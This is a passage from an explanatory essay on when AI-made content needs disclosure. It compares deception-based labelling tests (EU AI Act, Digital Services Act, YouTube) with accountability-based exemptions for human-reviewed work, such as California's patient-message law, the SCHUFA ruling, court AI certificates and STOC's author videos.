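| A celebrity's authorised AI double praises a car | Label | No label | No label, because viewers can identify the celebrity |
| A real bottle of supplements stands in an AI-generated gym | Probably no label | No label | No label |
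| A hotel removes tourists from its footage | Probably a label, if the hotel looks quieter than it is | No label | No label |

### Audiences that differ and expectations that change

A test of deception has to specify who might be deceived. The advertising framework uses the standard of a reasonable consumer, but for deep fakes the European Commission rejects the average person as the standard and considers the whole foreseeable audience. If children or people who know little about AI would be misled, that may be enough to meet the Commission's test.

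The choice of test can affect many people. If five million people watch a parody of a politician and 3% take it seriously, it misleads 150,000. The industry's test probably wouldn't require a label, because a reasonable consumer would get the joke, but the EU's might. Misleading 150,000 people could matter a great deal in a close election, but would hardly matter if the joke were about a singer's haircut. A sensible rule would therefore accept a smaller share of misled people when the stakes are higher. A rule that protected even the most credulous viewers regardless of the stakes would require labels on nearly all realistic AI content, and people would stop noticing them.

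Reviewers will also disagree. Giegerich, who led work on the industry framework, told AdExchanger that three people could have three opinions about an AI picture of a celebrity drinking coffee from a chain the celebrity hates. Advertisers could reduce the guesswork by showing the unlabelled advertisement to a few hundred people and asking what they believed. According to PPC Land, the framework's recommended pilots measure whether people notice labels, how labels affect clicks and sales, and how long decisions take. These measurements don't show whether the unlabelled advertisement misled anyone.

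The framework's question about what consumers expect from normal production could also let an industry reduce its own duties by using more AI. Once most furniture shops use AI-generated rooms, shoppers will expect them, and a shop could argue that they no longer need a label. Some of that reduction would be reasonable, because people who correctly recognise an AI-generated room aren't misled by it. But a shopper who knows that many shops use AI still can't tell whether a particular sofa has the colour and shape in the picture. As with the guidelines' distinction for chatbots, a label should become unnecessary only when people can recognise what they are looking at, however common AI is.

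### People who won't comply

The EU's test doesn't require intent, so it covers companies that mislead people through carelessness or optimism as well as forgers who set out to mislead voters. The forgers will ignore the rule, but regulators can identify and fine the companies.

Advertisers also have a reason to judge their own work leniently. Under both the EU's rules and the industry's, the advertiser first decides whether an advertisement could mislead people. If a label might reduce clicks by nearly a third, a borderline case will often look harmless to the person deciding. New York's law leaves less room for leniency because it is easier to establish whether an advertisement contains a synthetic performer.

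Someone else has to label forgers' work. Since May 2026, YouTube has automatically added labels when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that a creator didn't disclose, and it can penalise creators who repeatedly fail to disclose. But its software detects signs of AI, which don't show whether a video would mislead anyone. An accurate AI reconstruction of a plane crash could get a label, while real footage of a different crash, posted under a false title, wouldn't.

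### Whether the rule should mention AI

People can make convincing fakes without AI. In 2019 a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi spread widely after someone used ordinary editing software to slow it to about three quarters of its normal speed, which made her seem to slur her words. The video misled viewers as much as an AI fake would have, but the AI Act's labelling duty wouldn't apply to it.

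The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does cover such videos. Its Article 35(1)(k) describes prominent markings for realistic images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic or truthful, and the European Commission confirms that it applies whatever tool someone used to make them. A separate duty for AI may seem unnecessary because the AI Act's wording is so similar.

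But the two laws apply to different parties. The platform rule covers only very large platforms and search engines, and lists marking as one of several measures they may take against systemic risks. It puts no duty on the person who made the fake, and it doesn't cover a poster, a company newsletter or a small news site. The AI Act puts the duty on the professional user, who knows what was done to the recording, while a platform usually has to guess. EU consumer law also bans misleading practices regardless of the tool, but only commercial ones, so it doesn't cover a fake confession by a politician.

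So there is a good case for a duty on makers, but it is harder to justify limiting that duty to AI. One reason to limit it is that AI lets a single person produce thousands of fakes cheaply. Another is that toolmakers can mark AI output automatically, which gives inspectors something to look for. These are strong reasons to require machine-readable marks on AI output, but weak reasons to leave the Pelosi video unlabeled because it was made without AI. If AI fakes are normally labeled, some viewers may take the lack of a label as a sign that the video is genuine.

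YouTube's earlier help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, covered realistic changes made with any audio, video or image editing tool, such as altering a recording so that a popular singer seems to miss a note. The current page covers only AI, so a creator who made the same change by hand would apparently have nothing to disclose. Listeners would think just as badly of the singer either way, though AI use may be easier for software to detect.

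A label that doesn't mention the tool could also be more useful to viewers. "This video has been slowed down" corrects the false belief directly, while viewers who see "AI-generated" have to work out what is wrong. This fits the American experiment in which "Manipulated" lowered belief in misleading posts more than "AI-generated" did.

### The five cases under a deception rule

The rule gives the right answer for the job applicant's cover letter, even when the job is proofreading. Most employers wouldn't be misled about anything important if software corrected the spelling. An employer hiring a proofreader would be, so that applicant should disclose the help, even if it changed only a few letters.

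The photograph of the damp wall is a harder case. If sharpening exaggerates the stain, it misleads the landlord, but the tenant who owes the disclosure may not know that the phone sharpened the picture. The phone's maker knows how the software works but doesn't know that anyone is using the picture in a dispute. The rule could fairly require the tenant to answer honestly if the landlord asks, but not to report processing that the tenant never noticed.

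An accurate news summary doesn't mislead readers about the report it summarises, so the rule requires a label only if readers care who wrote the summary and would guess wrongly. A false byline would clearly count as misleading. The rule is less helpful when nobody has checked the summary, because the publisher doesn't know whether it contains a false statement and so can't tell whether it would mislead readers.

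The rule suits the cloned voice best. The rule applies equally whether the forger cloned the whole recording, cloned one sentence or cut real sentences together without AI. Viewers who find the Harris video on a comedy channel may recognise it as satire, but people who see it reposted without explanation may not. The European Commission doesn't expect makers to plan for reposting beyond the audience they could foresee, so whoever reposts the video, or the platform, would have to add the missing context.

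The patient who receives the doctor's reply probably believes that the doctor considered the question carefully. That belief is true if the doctor did so, even though AI wrote the words, but false if the doctor approved the draft in three seconds. The false belief could affect whether the patient keeps taking the medicine. The reply could have the same text in both cases, and the label "AI-drafted" would be accurate in both, so the patient couldn't tell from the label whether the doctor had considered the question carefully.

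## Thresholds based on who answers for the result

When a clinic's reply turns out to be wrong, the patient needs a doctor to hold responsible, and it matters less whether a model typed the words. A rule could therefore ask whether someone checked the work and answers for it. The argument for such a rule runs:

1. Accountability requires a person or organisation that others can identify, that can explain and correct the work, and that bears the consequences if it is wrong.
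2. Saying that AI made the work, or naming the model, supplies nobody of this kind.
3. Someone who has checked the work and answers for it does meet the requirement, even if AI wrote every word.
4. So people are owed a disclosure only where AI use leaves nobody who checked the work, or where it hides how an error arose.

### Whether the argument holds

A fairly standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In 2007 he described it as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Several people can share the responsibilities this creates. At a newspaper, a reporter explains the work, an editor corrects it and the publisher pays any damages. Dividing the work becomes a problem when it leaves nobody able to do one of these things.

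A Canadian case supports the claim that naming a tool isn't enough. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested to a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Naming the tool can still help people identify its maker, who may have more money than the user, but the maker usually can't explain why a newspaper trusted the output and printed it.

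The third premise is the most doubtful because it assumes that the person who answers for the work has checked it. A publisher could promise to compensate anyone harmed by its articles without ever reading the articles.

The conclusion also covers only one purpose of disclosure. A reader who avoids AI writing on principle still has a reason to want a label on a carefully checked article. A label may also be too weak a remedy when nobody has checked the work, since most patients would rather have a rule against unchecked medical advice than a label on it.

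If a notice is the right remedy, "No person has checked this" would be clearer than "AI-generated". In Altay and Gilardi's study, readers took an unexplained AI label to mean that AI had done everything, which is often untrue.

### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

EU law already applies a rule like this to published text on matters of public interest. The publisher must label AI-made text unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The exemption doesn't cover deep fakes, so a cloned voice needs a label even if an editor has approved it.

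The European Commission's guidelines require a reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Editorial control also counts if the editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A grammar check, a quick approval, review by another AI system or simply having an editorial policy doesn't count. The exemption lapses if someone has AI rewrite the article after the editor signs off.

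In one of the guidelines' examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The summary needs a label unless an editor has reviewed it. A self-published AI book on climate change needs one unless a competent person has reviewed it. A fantasy novel falls outside the rule because it doesn't inform the public about anything.

The publisher must also make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find. It can put them in its website's terms and conditions, although the Commission does not accept an AI notice there. The difference makes sense because every reader needs the notice, while only those with a complaint need the contact details.

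The weak point is proving that a review took place. Under the voluntary code, signatories that aren't media companies commit to a written policy that identifies the responsible party and describes the staff and procedures for review. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. But as Freshfields notes, the code expressly doesn't require a record of each review. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, warns that an undocumented review will be hard for a company to rely on if anyone asks about it. A publisher could therefore follow the code and still be unable to show that a particular article qualified.

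A regulator could catch the worst cases by comparing the number of editors with the number of articles they approve. If one editor approves 300 articles in an eight-hour day, each gets an average of 96 seconds at most, which isn't enough to check the facts. This comparison wouldn't catch an editor who approves ten articles a day but reads only six. Mandatory records would help catch that editor, but they would burden small publishers and could reveal journalists' sources. The code says its review rules must not endanger those sources.

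### California's rule for patient messages

California applied the same idea to medicine. *California AB 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. They must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. *Section § 1339.75* of the California Health and Safety Code specifies where the notice goes, such as at the start and end of an audio message and on screen throughout a video.

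Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. Physicians who break the law answer to the state's medical regulators, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). In August 2026 the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the notice requirement as existing law.

The notice is better than the caption "made with AI" because it also tells the patient whom to contact. A reviewed message doesn't include those instructions, but the patient normally has the name of the doctor who sent it.

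The exemption also gives clinics a reason to overstate how much they review. A clinic that expects patients to trust a message less if it carries an AI notice can avoid the notice by having a doctor click "approve". California's standard for medical advice is less explicit than the EU's for newspaper articles. The California law doesn't define "read and reviewed", so it's unclear whether the doctor must check the draft against the patient's records or only read it.

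### When a human decision only repeats the machine's

In a German credit dispute, the EU's highest court considered how much a human decision counts if people nearly always follow a machine. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA gave her a score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

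EU data protection law generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score counts as such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient.

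Part of the Court's reasoning was about who could explain the result. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe the woman an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. She could have ended up without an explanation from either company, even though both had people in charge.

Under the ruling, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how heavily the lender relied on it. National courts must determine that, and German courts have reached differing results, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes one case, in which a court in Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind a consumer's score of 85.96%.

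The judgment concerns decisions about people and doesn't govern labels on text, but its reasoning applies well beyond credit. On the day of the ruling, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) extended that reasoning to AI that sorts job applications or selects patients for a medical study. Whoever makes the final decision needs the expertise and time to question the AI's suggestion. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) draws on later national cases and adds that review is rubber-stamping if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it.

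These conditions would also be a sensible test for patient messages. A doctor with two hundred drafts to approve between appointments doesn't have time to question them, even if the clinic's policy requires it.

The rate at which reviewers accept a model's drafts is a poorer test of whether they are checking them. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 replies, of which 50 contain a serious error. A doctor who catches 90% of the errors and changes nothing else sends 955 drafts unchanged. A doctor who reads nothing sends all 1,000. Both accept at least 95% of the drafts, though only the first is reviewing them. A clinic could tell them apart by adding 20 drafts with known errors to the queue and blocking those drafts from reaching patients. The first doctor should catch about 18, and the second none.

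### How well people check AI output

In one such test, a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If doctors missed errors at that rate in the example above, about 33 of the 50 faulty replies would reach patients. Doctors might take more care with real patients, or less when they are busy.

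Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Doctors may review drafts less carefully as models improve. A doctor who finds an error in every twentieth draft has a reason to keep looking, but one who finds an error in every thousandth will probably stop. Patients could still be safer, because a doctor who misses every error would let through only one in 1,000 drafts, compared with 33 in the example. But the doctor's approval would then add almost nothing to the accuracy of the message, and would mainly identify whom the patient can blame for an error.

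### Certificates and signatures in court

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Some judges responded by requiring certificates about AI use. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had lawyers certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI-drafted language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

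Other courts rely on the duties lawyers already accept when they sign a filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, their signature certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the filing's facts and legal arguments. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed an AI certificate in 2023 but dropped the idea in 2024, reminding lawyers that using AI does not excuse sanctionable conduct.

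The signature duty seems the better permanent rule. A lawyer who cites an invented case breaks that duty, whether the case came from a chatbot or a careless assistant. The certificate adds a reminder, which may help people who represent themselves and don't know a lawyer's duties. But as AI spreads through legal research tools, lawyers will attach the same certificate to nearly every filing, and judges will learn little from it.

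Courts are unusually well placed to hold people accountable, because a judge can look up a citation in minutes, knows who signed the brief and can punish that person. Even so, courts around the world have found invented citations in hundreds of filings, so making signers answerable doesn't ensure that they check what they sign.

A signature is also less useful for testimony. In New South Wales, Australia, rules that took effect in 2025 require a declaration in witness statements that generative AI did not produce their content. For written legal arguments, the author must verify that the citations exist and are accurate. It matters whose words are in a witness statement because a lawyer can't check a witness's memory the way they can check a citation against a database.

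### Asking authors to explain the work

Checking a new mathematical proof can take an expert weeks, so a conference can't verify every paper as easily as a judge can look up a case. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting in response to AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them.

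Authors submitting to STOC may use AI, but every listed author must be human, and the authors are fully responsible for the contents. They must submit under their own names, partly so that they stand behind their work. They must disclose substantive AI use but needn't disclose light editing of their own text. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the hardest steps. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets authors use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers needn't watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

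The video shows whether someone can explain the work, which a disclosure statement can't show. A reviewer who reads "AI found the main lemma" still doesn't know whether any author understands the lemma. Someone who had AI find a proof and then studied it until they could teach it would pass, and should, because they could answer for the proof.

A recording is still an imperfect test because the author can rehearse a script that AI wrote, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions. Live questioning of a random sample of authors would be harder to fake. The workload of watching the videos looks manageable. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, so at 25 minutes each the videos would take about 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one member watches each video. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so the experiment has no results yet.

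Researchers disagree about whether they also need to disclose AI use. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, on the TYPES mailing list, one contributor argued that authors shouldn't have to acknowledge it because they already accept responsibility for the correctness of their work. They also pointed out that AI can make papers more reliable by helping authors produce machine-checked proofs. The ACM, the society behind STOC, leans toward this view. Its authorship policy, quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, sets expectations for responsible use instead of asking authors to disclose every use.

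This position is strong for a machine-checked proof, because readers don't have to trust the author that the proof is correct. They still need someone to explain why the result matters and to check whether the computer verified the statement that the paper announces. Disclosure also helps to assign credit, because knowing who is responsible for errors doesn't settle who deserves it. Feige (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, has proposed requiring researchers to disclose how much AI contributed.

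The position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, is stricter. Authors may use AI in their research, but they must substantially write the paper themselves, state how they used AI and attest that they followed the rule. A position paper offers its authors' own reasoning, so the writing is a larger part of the contribution than in a paper whose value lies in a proof. The conference can reject papers whose authors broke the rule, but only if it detects the violation.

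### What the public needs and what investigators need

Most readers don't need a log of prompts and edits, but someone investigating an error may. An accountability rule therefore needs a short public notice and a more detailed private record.

| Who needs the information | What would help them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reader or patient | Who is responsible and how to reach them; a warning if nobody checked the work | Before relying on it |
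| Editor or supervisor | What AI drafted and what the author verified | Before approving it |
| Auditor or regulator | Time spent on reviews, changes made, results of tests with planted errors | At regular intervals |
| Court or injured person | The model and version, the instructions it received, its draft, the reviewer and the final text | After something goes wrong |

The EU's code lets publishers choose whether to record the nature of a review and the type of AI involvement. A sensible compromise would be to require records of individual reviews where an error could injure someone, and only a general policy elsewhere. A clinic's software could automatically store the model's draft, the final message and the time between them. These clinic records would contain sensitive health information and let employers monitor staff closely, so they would need limits on access and a deletion date.

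Records don't help injured people who don't know to ask for them. A patient harmed by a wrong dose will assume the doctor made a mistake, and may never find out that a model suggested the dose. The clinic should therefore disclose AI's part in a message when a patient asks or when the clinic discovers an error, even if the doctor's review made a notice unnecessary when the message was sent.

Suppose 40 clinics use the same model and each sends out one wrong dose a year because of it. If each clinic blames its own doctor, 40 doctors get a warning and the model stays as it is. A regulator can easily see the pattern if the clinics report the model's part in the errors.

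An explanation also has to be specific enough to use. Mike describes how Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna, a payments company, in 2022. Klarna had listed the kinds of data behind its automated credit decisions, but not the circumstances that would lead to a refusal, so a rejected customer couldn't tell what to challenge. Companies can't avoid this requirement by claiming trade secrecy. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that a court or regulator, which can see the details a company won't publish, must weigh the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

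### When a responsible person isn't enough

In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about looking after one another. The email ended with a note that its text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Although the email came from an identifiable office, students were offended that the senders had left a message about human community to a machine. Their complaints weren't about factual errors. An associate dean apologised.

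An accountability rule cannot resolve this objection. Someone who sends a condolence letter written by a chatbot can read it, mean it and defend every sentence, and the bereaved friend may still feel cheated. Fang and colleagues found that a writer's effort made little difference to whether people wanted disclosure, but they asked about texts such as cover letters and tutorials, where readers mostly want a good result. A condolence letter is valuable partly because someone took the trouble to write it. The law doesn't need to require disclosure in condolence letters, but people who use AI to write one should expect their friends to mind.

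Some responsible parties also can't pay for the harm they cause. A self-published author might have AI write a guide to edible mushrooms, look it over and publish it under their real name. If a reader is poisoned, they can recover little from an author with no savings or insurance. A warning before the purchase would have helped more. Where mistakes can cause serious injury, a rule should either keep requiring the notice unless a qualified person has reviewed the text, or make someone who can pay, such as the shop, share the liability.

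Some people who answer for a result can't explain how the AI reached it. A doctor, for example, can't reconstruct why a model suggested a particular dose. This is less of a problem if the doctor can still explain why the dose seemed right for this patient, and a doctor who can't do that shouldn't have sent the message. The bank in the SCHUFA case was in a worse position because it lacked the information to judge the score at all.

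Naming a responsible person may protect the organisation that caused the problem. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a clinic gives its doctors five seconds per draft and then blames them for the errors, patients can complain about a doctor, but it is the clinic that could fix the cause. Responsibility should therefore also fall on whoever sets the workload.

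### The five cases under an accountability rule

The job applicant signs the cover letter, can discuss it at an interview and loses the job if it contains lies, so the rule doesn't require disclosing the spelling correction. The rule doesn't require disclosure for the proofreading job either, but it should, because the employer wants evidence of proofreading skill, and the applicant's willingness to answer for the letter isn't evidence of that.

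The tenant is responsible for the photograph of the damp wall but may be unable to explain how the phone processed the image. The tenant should therefore keep the original file as a record and hand it over if the landlord disputes the stain. The landlord can also visit and inspect the wall, which would do more to resolve the dispute than any file.

The rule works best for the news summary, because it depends on whether the editor checked the words, not on whether the editor changed them. The summary needs no label if the editor checked every sentence against the report, but it does if the editor reworded it without opening the report. In both cases, readers should be able to find out whom to contact about a mistake.

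Nobody answers for the cloned voice, so the rule requires disclosure, but the forger won't comply. If a rival campaign published the recording under its own name and with its lawyers' approval, the rule would wrongly exempt it from disclosure. Voters would know whom to blame but would still hear a confession the candidate never made. Accountability therefore can't replace the rule against misleading people here, and the EU is right not to extend its editorial exemption to deep fakes.

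Whether the doctor's reply needs a notice depends on how carefully the doctor reviewed it. If the doctor compared the draft with the patient's records and would defend the advice, a notice does little to help the patient hold someone responsible. But a draft approved in three seconds is in practice an unchecked AI reply, and the patient should be told so. California's exemption treats the two messages alike unless someone investigates what "read and reviewed" meant in each case. The patient can't tell from the message how it was reviewed, so the clinic has to test its reviewers and keep records that would show the difference.
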